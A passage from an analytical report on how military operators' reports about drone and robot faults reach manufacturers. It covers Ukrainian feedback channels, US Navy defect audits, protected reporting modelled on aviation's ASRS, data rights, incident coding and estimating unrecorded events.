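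The lack of reports on failed innovations is an even bigger gap. For every invention in the news, there were probably several that did not work, and journalists rarely heard about them. Berthelsen and Hartmann say this gives a "much too positive" sense of how capable, safe and efficient users are as innovators.

The lack of failed cases also weakens the case for the five conditions. All five were present in one country at the same time, and the study has no comparison group of units that lacked one. It therefore can't show which conditions were necessary, or whether units that failed had the same advantages. Comparing brigades with and without workshops would help, if the data could be obtained. It is safer to draw the study's more modest conclusion that other armies shouldn't expect Ukraine's results simply from giving soldiers more freedom, because few of them have so many engineers in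 uniform.

### New radio software, and what followed

A 2024 change to the drones' radio software illustrates the tight feedback loop between units and manufacturers. Before then, Russian jammers were cutting the link between many Ukrainian drones and their pilots. The drones used civilian radio equipment with weak signals that a nearby jammer could easily drown out. Crews hardly needed to write a report about the problem, because they could see their drones falling.

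Small teams of Ukrainian programmers adapted two open-source civilian programs, one for the radio link and one for flight control. They designed the new versions to work with parts soldiers already used, so units did not have to wait for new equipment. Early versions encrypted the link and could change channels automatically, a task pilots would have struggled to do while flying. Pilots still steered the drone and could also change channels by hand.

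Schwennesen and colleagues date the software's widespread adoption to spring 2024. They say that far fewer drones were then lost to this kind of jamming and that the Russians "reacted with panic". They don't give loss rates from before and after, so it is hard to tell how large the improvement was. But the Russians switched their main method to jamming the drones' video feed to the pilot, which suggests that the software had made a real difference.

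The programmers kept revising the software. Later versions show pilots live statistics on interference, which help them avoid jammers and let crews report something more precise than a lost signal. Video jamming is still a problem in 2026, and units now have more equipment to set up because of the remedies.

The date of the first complaint in this case is not public, and units seem to have done most of the testing in combat. The process was fast largely because nobody had to approve it. Speed would be a weaker argument for skipping approval if the software had chosen targets instead of radio channels.

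Another change came more slowly, through the government. Drone pilots often sat beside their antennas, where they were easy to find, and a pilot concentrating on the screen could miss an incoming drone. Around the middle of 2025, Brave1, the state's defence-technology cluster, began to prioritise equipment that lets pilots work from a distant bunker. By July 2026 this had become standard for interceptors and was spreading to bombers, according to Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, in RBC-Ukraine's *За рік на Brave1 Market було продано дронів на понад 35 млрд*. The change protected operators without automating anything, and it shows why it helps to have someone who can see the same danger across many units.

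### What the state has added

Hrytseniuk says that manufacturers can't talk to every unit, and that without a common platform each part of the armed forces ends up working with its own set of companies. In 2025 Brave1 opened an online marketplace to deal with this, describing it as "the Amazon for the military" and saying that soldiers often did not know what was already for sale. Delo.ua's *Військові зможуть замовляти дрони під конкретні завдання через Brave1 Market* reports that units will also be able to order drones for a particular task, specifying features such as the camera and type of radio link. Manufacturers can learn from these orders what units want before a drone is built, but not how it performs afterwards.

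A points scheme gives manufacturers some of the missing information. Units earn points for confirmed results, mostly hits on enemy targets, and spend them on equipment in the marketplace. By July 2026 they were spending points worth about 5 billion hryvnias a month, or more than $100 million. According to ArmyInform's *Real-Time feedback* (2026), manufacturers have since January been able to see the number of hits their products make, the types of target, the distance from the front line, how their products rank among similar ones and which units use them best.

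The points scheme gives the state far more data than voluntary reports would, because units have a strong reason to document their successes. They have little reason to document failures. If a drone's software locks onto the wrong object and the pilot breaks off the attack, the unit earns no points, although engineers need to know about the error. The scheme may also tempt units to choose targets that earn more points or are easier to film.

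The list of data for manufacturers doesn't include the number of flights, so it can also make a poor drone look good. If crews fly one model 1,000 times and hit 300 targets, and fly another 400 times and hit 200, the first has more hits and probably more points, even though it succeeded on 30 per cent of its flights and the second on 50 per cent. A mediocre product could survive for quite a while if it were cheap and widely available, although Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, said that ineffective products would not survive this kind of open competition.

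A manufacturer that knows which units get the best results can call them for advice, but it would probably learn more about faults from the units with the worst results.

The Defence Procurement Agency runs a separate marketplace, DOT-Chain Defence, which began with 12 brigades in July 2025. In October the agency began letting soldiers rate drones from one to five and comment on matters such as build quality and resistance to interference. Soldiers in the pilot had asked for this, and staff had visited brigades and run surveys to find out what else soldiers wanted, according to the agency's *New Feature in DOT-Chain Defence* (2025). At first only the military could see the reviews. This may have encouraged franker criticism, but it also meant that the reviews informed buyers and did not yet reach manufacturers. The agency planned to let manufacturers read the reviews and reply, which would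 go further than the star ratings on the US Army's marketplace.

More than 500 units can now order through DOT-Chain, and over a million items passed through it in its first year. However, according to LB.ua's *Раніше це був закритий клуб* (2026), the defence ministry is moving purchases to tenders decided mainly by the lowest price. If price decides, a manufacturer gains much less from a good rating, and the cost of keeping engineers at the front puts it at a disadvantage.

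The most promising design is "My Technologies", a module that the ministry may never have finished. In June 2025 it planned to add the module to Army+, an app with 800,000 verified military users. A soldier would enter a product's serial number and describe the fault, and the app would identify the supplier, who would have to respond by a deadline. The ministry would count the incidents for each supplier and use the figures when deciding what to buy. Ukrainian Military Pages' *Fast Feedback for Ukrainian Weapons in Army+ App* (2025) gives the ministry's example of a drone that crashes 10 kilometres out. The supplier replies that another brigade has had the same problem and explains what to do with the antenna.

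This would combine the speed of a chat message with the duty to reply that makes American deficiency reports useful. According to dev.ua's *Development is currently underway*, the ministry also told more than 200 drone manufacturers about "Feedback", a similar service that would accept photos and videos. It is unclear whether soldiers ever got either service.

The ministry has also used Army+ for surveys. The first four led to a video course on drones and a way to request a transfer between units, according to UNN's *Survey in Army+*. These results were useful, but they changed training and administration rather than the drones.

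| Channel | What it measures | What it encourages | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave1 Market orders | What units want and buy | Comparing products and specifying needs | How the product performed |
| Points | Confirmed results | Documenting successes | Failed flights and their causes |
| DOT-Chain ratings | Users' opinions | Advising other units | The views of units that don't write reviews |
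| Army+ fault reports (planned) | Faults and replies for each supplier | Reporting individual faults | Flights without a fault |
| Army+ surveys | Answers to the ministry's questions | Giving an opinion quickly | Problems the ministry didn't ask about |

Even with these additions, Ukrainians don't regard the problem as solved. In May 2026 the 7th Air Assault Corps (2026) held a forum with manufacturers where one topic was how to build effective feedback mechanisms. It was the first formation at that level to hold such an event with the manufacturers' association. Two months later, LB.ua's *Як виробники і військові шукають рішення для якісного та швидкого зворотного звязку* (2026) reported that speakers still raised the issue at every industry event.

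### The costs of direct contact

When every unit can ask for its own changes, equipment soon differs from one unit to another. Andrei Kushniarou, a commander in the Da Vinci Wolves battalion and a specialist in ground robots, told Euromaidan Press that many units have a "terrible zoo" of 20 or 25 types of robot. None of them works as delivered, so the units modify them all. Two robots of the same model may then behave differently, and a report about one may not apply to the other. A field change can also break a function that had already been tested.

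Manufacturers have their own reasons to want fewer versions. The KSE Institute (September 2026) surveyed 131 people from defence production and concluded that the main challenge was shifting from inventing products to producing proven ones at scale. Manufacturers also plan no more than about six months ahead because the state can't offer them long-term contracts, according to LB.ua's *Як виграти технологічну війну якщо ворог переважає в ресурсах* (2026). A company with a six-month horizon can fix a loose connector, but it has less reason to spend a year investigating why its software occasionally picks the wrong target.

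Direct contact also depends on personal ties. Schwennesen and colleagues describe informal networks, often based on family. If the one sergeant who knows the engineer is killed or transferred, the unit may lose contact with the company. A fix may be recorded only in an old chat, where a new crew facing the same fault won't find it. Berthelsen and Hartmann add that many armies would rightly worry about the security of these chats.

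The best-known units get the most attention from manufacturers because they have more skilled people and the points scheme helps them buy more equipment. Kushniarou says that units such as Azov and Khartia have nearly solved the problem of analysing their own needs, while many other brigades have no analysts. Some robot operators in those brigades have used the same supply route for half a year. An engineer who talks mainly to Azov could conclude that a robot's route-planning menu is clear, even though an inexperienced crew elsewhere can't use it.

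Letting commanders choose suppliers whose staff they know well creates a risk of corruption. Berthelsen and Hartmann raise this possibility but don't document any cases. The public allegations mostly concern officials higher up. Serhiy "Flash" Beskrestnov, a well-known radio specialist, has accused officials of lobbying for particular companies, according to dev.ua's *Serhiy "Flash" called on arms manufacturers to remain silent about lobbying officials*. RBC-Ukraine's *Виробники заявляють про порушення під час тендерів на дрони* reports that a manufacturer complained to the anti-corruption bureau about how the Defence Procurement Agency ran a drone tender. These are only accusations, but they suggest that taking decisions away from units wouldn't remove the risk.

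The most serious drawback is harm to users. Berthelsen and Hartmann note that during the uncoordinated experiments early in the war, soldiers used faulty systems in critical situations, with high casualties. It can also be hard to establish who was responsible. If a volunteer wrote the software, a company built the drone and a workshop modified it just before the flight, each can reasonably blame the others. Schwennesen and colleagues found that after-action reviews, which could establish responsibility, had not kept up with the pace of change.

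### Foreign suppliers

Foreign companies have less direct contact with Ukrainian units, and their equipment has often disappointed Ukrainian users. Units near Kramatorsk told Schwennesen and colleagues that the Switchblade was "not up to the job". The Switchblade is an American munition that circles over an area while its operator watches the video and selects a target, which it can then track by itself. The article does not specify the model or the conditions, or include a reply from the manufacturer, AeroVironment. Other buyers could take the verdict as a warning, but an engineer would need far more detail to act on it.

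Reuters reported that Anduril's drones also fell short in Ukraine. The company has replied to its critics that setbacks are part of development, and gave the example of an Altius drone that was quickly repaired. The example doesn't show how soon Anduril hears about a failure from a Ukrainian crew.

Another foreign drone company, which Berthelsen and Hartmann do not name, gave a more useful response. Its representative said that feedback from Ukraine had not given the company a full idea of how its drones were performing. The developers went to the front to fly the drones themselves and were surprised by how different the missions were from exercises.

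The founder of the Ukrainian firm First Contact has proposed special units in which soldiers with engineering skills would test Western weapons together with the manufacturers. The founder estimates that about 70 per cent of these weapons are ineffective at the front without further work, according to dev.ua's *These should be special forces, which gather brilliant engineers*. This is a rough guess from someone in the Ukrainian arms business, but the proposal doesn't depend on it. The units would give foreign engineers a regular contact at the front, which most of them now have to find for themselves.

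### Russia's equivalent

Much less is reliably known about how Russian operators reach designers. Schwennesen and colleagues, drawing on captured equipment and intercepted communications, conclude that Russia changes its designs more slowly than Ukraine but can produce a successful one in much larger numbers. Their best example is a secure radio link called Kuznechik. Its developer had seen the need for it by 2023, before Ukraine's new radio software came into wide use, but says procurement officials at first derided it. It later worked well during the fighting in Kursk. If this account is right, Russia had capable engineers who knew about the problem, and the delay came from officials who could have acted on it.

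The picture of an inventive Ukraine and a slow, rigid Russia calls for some caution. Berthelsen and Hartmann noted how closely it matches the image Ukraine wants Western audiences to have. Some of the sources may also be biased, since Schwennesen has a medal from the Ukrainian parliament and the developer of Kuznechik has an obvious grievance. Russian forces also changed their jamming methods quickly in 2024 and have worked on copying the Ukrainian software that forced the change.

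Russia has since built at least one formal channel. In October 2026 its defence ministry announced a service that gives drone manufacturers combat recordings for training AI models, and 40 companies had already registered, according to CNews' *Российским производителям БПЛА открыли доступ к военным данным для обучения ИИ* (2026). The service checks the companies' work against a standard set of categories, which should make that work easier to combine. Recordings may be more useful than the totals on Ukraine's dashboards for improving target recognition, but engineers will still need pilots' accounts to interpret some of the recordings.

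## Why reports go missing, and how to combine them across services

Every feedback channel, from a deficiency form to a chat with an engineer, misses some of what operators see. The amount is hard to measure because auditors can easily count only the reports that people filed. The best evidence concerns defective spare parts in the US Navy. A defective pump is much simpler to report than an odd decision by a robot, since a mechanic can hold the pump and everyone agrees on what it should do. If reports of defective parts go missing, reports about autonomous systems probably go missing more often.

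### An audit of missing reports

The evidence comes from *Defense Inventory* (2001), a report by GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the US government for Congress. From 1997 to 1999, the Navy received about 6,500 reports a year of parts that were defective when mechanics installed them. GAO's auditors visited ship and aircraft units and learned that many other defects never reached the reporting system.

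Navy units varied widely in how many of their defects they reported. One unit that handled munitions reported most of them. An aircraft squadron knew the rules and documented its defects, but its commander said it rarely reported them because it had no incentive to. At one shipbuilding office, the Navy cut the full-time post for deficiency reports and gave the work to someone who already had another job. The office had filed about 200 reports a year, but in 2000 it filed 34. If the number of defects stayed about the same, roughly five in six of the expected reports were missing. GAO warned that these cases might not be typical and gave no percentage for the whole Navy.

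Missing reports can make products look better than they are. In March 2001 the Pentagon was preparing to tell Congress that a fall in the number of investigated reports might mean that products were improving. After GAO described its findings, the Pentagon added that the measure was invalid if users' feedback never entered the system. It would be easy to make the same mistake with a fleet of robots.

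The reports that did arrive were often of little use to engineers. Of 19,124 reports, 72 per cent did not identify a specific cause and 70 per cent did not identify who was responsible. By 2005 the Navy had improved its training, incentives and software, but it told GAO that it would not start reporting regularly on the programme's results.

A newer audit, the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Navy Defective Parts and Contractor Restitution* (2026), is more encouraging. When a defect might affect other parts in stock, the Navy is supposed to search for them, and it had done so, or had a good reason not to, for 20 of the 21 types of part sampled. But the auditors started from filed reports, so the share of defects that goes unreported today is still unknown.

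### Fear of blame and protected reporting

An operator who reports a near miss may be confessing to a mistake. The best-known remedy is civil aviation's US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts its origin. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines' pilots.

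The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. Pilots had reason not to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Within four months the FAA agreed to let NASA, which has no such power, receive the reports instead.

A report goes through these steps, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021):

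1. A pilot, mechanic, drone operator or anyone else sends NASA a description, with their name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. NASA's analysts check whether it concerns a crime, an accident or an urgent hazard, and may contact the reporter for more detail.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
4. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved.
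5. NASA warns whoever can fix the problem, and publishes lessons from the reports.

People who file reports get two kinds of protection. First, the reports are confidential, and the FAA will not ask NASA for one or use one to punish anybody. Second, if the FAA learns of a violation some other way, for example from an air traffic controller, it may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who reported to NASA within ten days, broke the rule by accident and has had no violation in the previous five years.

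Neither protection covers crimes or accidents, and NASA forwards those reports with the names attached. The waiver also excludes cases that reveal a lack of competence. It applies only to the FAA's penalties, so a commander could still punish a military pilot. Under the same rules, a Navy scheme in June 2025 would not have protected the dock operator whose mistake apparently led to the capsized towboat, because that was an accident, but it would have protected an operator who made the same mistake a week earlier and caught it in time. Excluding accidents is sensible, since they are usually investigated anyway.

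NASA also bars the system's analysts from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time. The FAA states that NASA has never breached confidentiality, and people seem to believe it, since the system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846 and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 250 reports. A military version would need enough analysts to read many minor reports. NASA admits that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

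The armed forces have partial equivalents. An older U.S. Navy aviation manual tells units to study near misses to remove hazards before an accident. Under an older Air Force rule, as GlobalSpec summarises it, safety investigators work separately from legal investigators, and the Air Force may use privileged safety information only to prevent accidents. The safety investigation normally takes priority over the legal one, but not after friendly fire. That exception is awkward for autonomous weapons, because friendly fire is among the events their designers most need honest reports about.

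The Department of Defense also requires the services to plan for aviation hazard programmes when they set the requirements for new aircraft. For drones, this applies only to Group 3 and above, roughly those over 25 kilograms. Most small attack drones, the type the Pentagon is buying fastest, are lighter than that, so the rule doesn't cover them.

Copying ASRS would be hard. If a company has only one robot operator on duty at night, deleting the operator's name does little to hide who wrote the report. Deleting the time and serial number would hide more, but engineers need both to find the robot's log. A neutral office could match the report with the log first and then remove the identifying details. It would also have to exclude possible war crimes, much as NASA excludes crimes, so that the scheme can't be used to hide harm to civilians.

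### Workload, silence and staff rotation

Protection doesn't help people who have no time to write reports. Officials told GAO that when mechanics had to choose between repairing equipment and filling in a form, they made the repair, which is usually the right choice. Units also have few people whose job is to collect reports. Army Times' *Sweeping probe faults Army, Marine training standards* (2021) describes a GAO investigation of accidents in crewed vehicles, in which a senior Marine safety official said a unit's safety officer might have an hour a day for safety. In 2019, 45 per cent of the Marines GAO surveyed did not know their unit had a safety officer.

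Software can fill in much of the minimum record, but someone still needs time to complete the rest. The shipbuilding office's experience suggests that a dedicated post matters a great deal. Passing refunds for defective parts on to the units that reported them may also help. The Navy often did not pass on these credits, and GAO recommended that it do so where appropriate.

People also stop reporting when nothing seems to come of it. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) shows how long an answer can take. In June 2025 the Osprey, a crewed aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, had 28 unresolved risks that officials had rated serious or medium. Their median age was about nine years. Some needed expensive engineering, so the delays were not necessarily due to neglect. But a mechanic who had reported one of these risks might well have left the service without hearing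 of a repair.

Replying to a report can take much less work than fixing the fault. ASRS returns the stamped strip as a receipt and publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons from reports, which gets more than 1.5 million reads a year. For a robot, the programme office could acknowledge each report on the day it arrives and write again when engineers have decided what to do. Even a disappointing answer, such as "We can't reproduce this, please send the next log", gives the operator a reason to report again.

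Staff rotation also interrupts the exchange between operators and engineers. An operator who reports a fault in March may have moved to another base by September, when an engineer has a question about it. New operators may not know that their unit reported the fault, so they may treat it as normal.

The Army's new robotics technicians could help operators' experience reach designers. The first ten graduated at Fort Bragg on 2 October 2026, according to *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators* (Lawrence, 2026). The job began in Special Forces, and the rest of the Army is considering it. The technicians are warrant officers, technical specialists who usually stay in one field for much of their careers. *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that they will advise commanders on how to use autonomous systems.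 The head of Special Forces training argues that autonomous warfare needs more than drone pilots and mechanics, an idea summed up in the headline *The real job of the Army's new 'robotics technicians' is constant adaptation* (Tucker, 2026).

Technicians who keep adapting machines will see many of the machines' faults and could easily become the engineers' regular contact. The Army should make collecting reports an explicit part of their job and set aside time for it. Otherwise, they may just fix problems locally, as Ukrainian workshops often do. Ten people are also far too few to cover the Army.

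### Secrecy, weak connections and data rights

Some reports exist but can't be shared. A list of the conditions in which a drone fails would be very useful to an enemy, so armed forces keep such lists secret, sometimes from each other. Taiwan's army told Reuters that it had received 131 Anduril drones in 2025 but declined to discuss how they performed.

One remedy is to split each report into a short header that more people could see and a classified part. The header could record that a drone lost navigation, kept flying and hurt nobody, while the classified part held the frequency, the place and the software's weakness. But headers that are harmless individually can reveal a secret when read together. If an army shared 200 headers in one month that all recorded lost navigation, a reader could work out that the enemy's new jammer was effective. The army would therefore have to delay the headers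 or share them only with close allies.

Poor connections also cause reports to go missing. Navy officials told GAO that missing information and misplaced parts were more likely among deployed units, which also use equipment in the hardest conditions. A reporting form should work offline and send automatically when a connection returns. The text is only a few kilobytes, so even a slow radio link can carry it in a second or so. The log can follow later under the same event number.

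Even a complete report may not help designers if the manufacturer holds the data needed to explain the defect. GAO found that a lack of access to contractors' information could prevent a full analysis. Sometimes a supplier replaced the part without identifying what had gone wrong, so the unit's problem was solved but the designers didn't learn its cause. Similarly, a software company can send an update that fixes the symptom without explaining the cause.

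Standard American defence contracts give the government broad rights to technical data and software that it paid to develop, and much narrower rights to what a company developed with its own money. Many drone makers now pay for their own development, so the government may get little by default. Logs from the field fit these categories badly, because the company wrote the software but soldiers' use of the machine produced the data. A good contract would therefore settle in advance:

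- who may copy the logs, and how soon after an event the company must hand over any that it holds
- which format the logs use, with the tools to read them
- whether the government may show them to other companies whose products form part of the same system
- what happens to the data if the company closes or loses the contract.

The third point would have mattered for the drone boats, whose hulls and autonomy software came from different companies. Manufacturers can reasonably object that logs reveal how their products work, and they may charge more or refuse to bid. The government can compromise by not demanding ownership of the source code or the learned model, because engineers can often trace a fault from the logs without it.

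The government also has to use the rights it gets. The DoD Inspector General found that the Navy could not show that contractors had repaired, replaced or refunded 49 defective parts worth $2.6 million. If the government can lose track of its right to a refund that easily, it can lose track of its right to log files too.

### Good news and the Navy's drone boats

Sellers and the offices that buy from them both have an interest in good news. In April 2025 the Navy's office for buying drone boats posted on LinkedIn about a successful demonstration of the software that controlled BlackSea's boats, calling it "a major step forward in advancing maritime autonomy". Over the next three months, drone boats had three serious failures in Navy tests, and the public learned the details mostly from the press.

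The first was the May exercise with Anduril's software. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen of the 30 boats idled. They stopped automatically, which may have been a sensible software precaution. But a boat that stops at night during an exercise is a hazard to other vessels, and crews were still towing boats ashore at nine the next morning.

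The four sailors who warned afterwards that people could die also complained of "continuous operational security violations", as Law in Action quotes from the *Wall Street Journal*. The newspaper described such comments as unusual for a routine report. They are the clearest written warning from operators in this case, though the sailors may have had a long and frustrating night. The Navy considered the exercise safely handled. The two views are closer than they seem, since nobody was reported hurt and the sailors were mainly warning about what could happen next.

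Anduril replied in a blog post, "We do fail … a lot". The company also denied that the failures indicated underlying flaws, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. Frequent test failures are normal for a company that tests a lot. But the sailors complained specifically that company representatives had misguided the military, and the number of failures has little bearing on that complaint.

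The second failure was the June capsizing. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a reprint of Jeans's investigation, adds that the rescued captain declined medical attention. The third was the July collision, in which the BlackSea boat hit the stalled Saronic boat on the starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive described this as apparently the first high-profile accident between two drone vessels.

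The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment to Reuters on the June and July accidents. L3Harris said it stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its product. A Pentagon spokesperson described the tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach, between operators and industry". The July collision involved other companies' boats, so it does not show that the four sailors were right. An operator on one company's boats could still have learned from failures on another's, but Manson reports that the rival companies agreed to share safety lessons only after the June accident.

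Claims and test results have also differed for aerial drones. In March 2025 Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said that its Altius drones had destroyed hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Russian targets. In November two Altius drones failed in Air Force tests, and neither failure was public until Reuters reported it. Luckey may have been right, since a drone can do well in combat and still fail a test. But a buyer who hears only about the successes can't judge how reliable the drone is.

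Contracts could weaken this incentive by requiring companies to report every failure to the government, along with the number of flights, and by punishing concealment more heavily than failure. Operators should also be able to send their reports to the government without going through the company's representative.

### Why the services' records do not add up

Even if every report arrived, an analyst would still struggle to count how often autonomous systems get too close to other vehicles, because each service keeps its records differently.

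The services have defined events differently. In 2018 the Army used its own processes to define types of aviation mishap, according to Air Force Times' *GAO raps Pentagon for not properly tracking aviation mishap data* (2018). The Pentagon and the services had agreed on 35 items of data for each mishap. GAO's *Military Aviation Mishaps* (2018) found that 10 to 17 of these items, depending on the service, did not follow a common standard, so officials had to reinterpret them by hand. None of the services' safety centres sent the Pentagon information on the human errors that contributed to mishaps.

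The Pentagon put common data standards into its safety systems in April 2024. After an update that November, however, GAO still listed the Pentagon's right to analyse the services' information on human errors as unresolved. That information is especially important for autonomous systems, because what looks like human error often starts with a confusing display.

Severity classes add another problem because they grade a mishap by the harm it caused, not the harm it could have caused. A Class A mishap kills or permanently disables someone, destroys an aircraft or costs at least $2.5 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine 'Concerning' Rise in Incidents*. The June capsizing was minor by that standard, although the captain could easily have drowned. A collision between two expensive drone boats with nobody nearby might get a higher grade.

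The records are also kept in different databases. Navy aviation staff enter deficiency reports in one system, which passes them to a second, while ship staff use the second directly. The Air Force keeps safety reports in a third. The Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force all fly the Osprey, but GAO found that they had not proactively shared hazard and accident reports with each other's units. They held no joint conference on the aircraft from 2020 to 2025. GAO's recommendations were still open in July 2026, although the Pentagon had set up a joint task force on aviation mishaps earlier that year.

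Finally, the services need a common measure of exposure. Crewed aviation usually counts accidents per 100,000 flight hours, but the choice of unit can change a comparison between boats and drones enormously. Suppose each fleet has four dangerous events in a year:

| | Small drones | Drone boats |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 4 | 4 |
| Hours in autonomous mode | 2,000 | 500 |
| Average mission | 15 minutes | 10 hours |
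| Missions | 8,000 | 50 |
| Events per 100,000 hours | 200 | 800 |
| Events per 100 missions | 0.05 | 8 |

The boats look 4 times as dangerous per hour and 160 times as dangerous per mission. Both figures are correct. A commander planning one mission needs the per-mission figure, while an engineer looking for a fault that builds up over time may prefer the hourly one. The simplest solution is for every service to record both hours and missions, and to count only the time when the autonomous function was on.

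### Coding a boat and an aircraft alike

Each service can keep its own system and still use a common code if it adds a few shared fields. The July 2025 boat collision and an earlier event in the air show how this could work. On 9 September 2019, an LC-130H, a crewed transport aircraft, had a near miss with a drone during an instrument approach in New York state. The Air National Guard (2019) recorded it in the Air Force's safety database as a "Near Midair Collision".

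| Shared field | Drone boats | Aircraft and drone |
|---|---|---|
| Event family | Vehicles too close | Vehicles too close |
| Contact | Yes | No |
| Date | July 2025 | 9 September 2019 |
| Setting | Sea, military test | Air, landing approach |
| Vehicle A | Uncrewed boat, moving | Crewed aircraft, moving |
| Vehicle B | Uncrewed boat, stalled | Drone |
| Who controlled A | Take from the boat's log | Crew |
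| Who controlled B | Nobody, while stalled | Ask the drone's operator, if found |
| Actual harm | Collision, nobody on board | None |
| Plausible worst harm | Deaths, if B had been crewed | Loss of the aircraft and its crew |
| Exposure | Hours and missions in the test | Approaches flown at the airfield |

An analyst could now find both events by searching for "vehicles too close"; a search for "Near Midair Collision" would not find both. Because contact is recorded in a separate field, near misses and accidents stay grouped together. The field for plausible harm identifies dangerous events even when the outcome was lucky, but it relies on judgement, and two coders may disagree. To test for this, the services could have two people code the same 50 events separately, then rewrite any field on which they often differ.

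Causes should have their own set of codes, because the recorded cause changes as investigators learn more. For the boats, an early coder might have entered "software failure" and a later one added "human error". The coding scheme should allow both, with the source and date of each entry. It also needs different values for "unknown" and "none". If a coder leaves the jamming field blank, nobody can tell whether there was no jamming or nobody checked.

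### NATO's lessons and shared incidents

Allies face the same problem on a larger scale. NATO has a Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre in Lisbon and an online portal where members can share what they have learned. NATO calls an observation a "lesson identified" once analysts have found the cause and proposed a remedy. It becomes a "lesson learned" only after somebody has carried out the remedy and, where necessary, checked that it worked. By this standard, many of what armies call lessons learned are only lessons identified. In 2025 NATO and Ukraine also opened a joint centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland, to bring Ukraine's combat experience into the alliance's training and planning.

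NATO's process works best for lessons about tactics or organisation that members can write up in a few pages. It is less suited to a fault in one version of a drone's software, because the manufacturer may have changed the software before the analysis is finished. Members also decide what to release, so a country that finds a weakness in its best weapon may keep it secret. Shared event headers would be faster and easier to release than a full lesson, especially among countries that have bought the same machine.

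Cooperation between rivals would have a narrower purpose. In 2021 the researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. It would aim to stop a drone's odd behaviour from starting a fight, for example by giving navies agreed ways to signal and consult. Rivals would be unlikely to exchange software logs, but they might tell each other that a boat had malfunctioned and was not attacking.

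Civil aviation offers a more ambitious precedent for cooperation among friendly countries. Since 1989, NASA has belonged to an international group of confidential reporting systems, which helps other countries develop their own. A military group could begin in the same way, by using common forms and removing names, and exchange sensitive details only once members trusted each other more.

Public databases already collect some military AI incidents, but they depend on press reports and their coding can be poor. The OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025) combines the June capsizing and the July collision in one entry. Its AI-generated summary attributes both to software glitches, although Manson's account of the June accident begins with an operator's mistake. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* covers the F/A-18 that a Patriot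 shot down in 2003. It wrongly describes the Army's Patriot as the Navy's, and two of its four press articles begin with the Tornado shootdown, a separate incident. These databases are useful for finding cases, but not for calculating rates.

### Estimating what nobody recorded

Once two systems use the same codes, analysts can compare their records to estimate how many events both missed. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, let them go and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

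Suppose a safety office logs 40 near misses with a type of robot in a year, and engineers who review the robots' logs find 30. Twelve events appear in both lists. The engineers' list therefore contains 12 of its 30 events, or 40 per cent, that the safety office also caught. If the safety office caught 40 per cent of all near misses, its 40 events imply a total of 100. In general:

estimated total = (events in the first list × events in the second list) / events in both

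The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different events, so an estimated 42 went unrecorded. Even if the method's assumptions hold, 12 matches are too few for a precise estimate, and random variation alone leaves a range of very roughly 65 to 130 for the total.

The most important assumption is independence: an event that one system catches must be no more or less likely to appear in the other. This is often false, because serious events tend to end up in both. Suppose the analysts split the same events by severity and estimate each group separately:

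| | Safety office | Log review | Both | Estimated total | Unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 12 | 10 | 8 | 15 | 1 |
| Minor | 28 | 20 | 4 | 140 | 96 |
| Sum | 40 | 30 | 12 | 155 | 97 |

The estimate of unrecorded events rises from 42 to 97, and nearly all of these events are minor. The first calculation was too low because the serious events produced most of the matches and made both systems look more thorough than they were. The estimate will instead be too high if units that file a safety report assume they needn't send their logs, because few events will then appear in both lists.

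Poor matching has a similar effect. If analysts miss four of the 12 matches because the lists use different clocks or names, the estimated total rises from 100 to 150. Analysts therefore need shared event numbers, or at least accurate times and serial numbers. Both lists must also cover the same robots over the same period and use the same definition of a near miss.

Even a careful estimate leaves out events that neither system could have caught. If a robot passes close behind a soldier who doesn't notice, and its sensors miss the soldier too, neither list can include the event. Engineers can find some of these cases only by filming the robots in ordinary use with separate cameras, and even a few days of footage would let them check the estimate.

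## Sorting reports and finding the cause

A programme office may receive hundreds of reports, many of which describe the same few faults in different words. Its engineers have to decide which faults to work on first and find out what caused them. They usually use a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), for which the US military issued a standard in 1985. Engineers call it a closed loop because a case stays open until somebody has shown that the fix works.

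### From report to closed case

Consider an invented reconnaissance drone that follows a planned route by itself while an operator supervises it. If it loses its radio link, it flies home automatically. Over a month, several units report that it turned round and flew home in the middle of a mission for no apparent reason. The case goes through seven steps:

1. **Merge duplicates.** An analyst links the reports that seem to describe the same fault.
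2. **Rank.** A board of engineers and operators sets a priority, based on how much harm the fault could do and how often it happens.
3. **Reproduce.** Testers try to make a drone do it again.
4. **Find the cause.** Engineers look for an explanation that fits the logs, the operators' accounts and the tests.
5. **Assign a fix.** One named person gets the job, the money and a deadline.
6. **Verify.** Testers check that the fault has gone and that the fix has broken nothing else.
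7. **Close.** The board closes the case and tells everyone who reported the fault.

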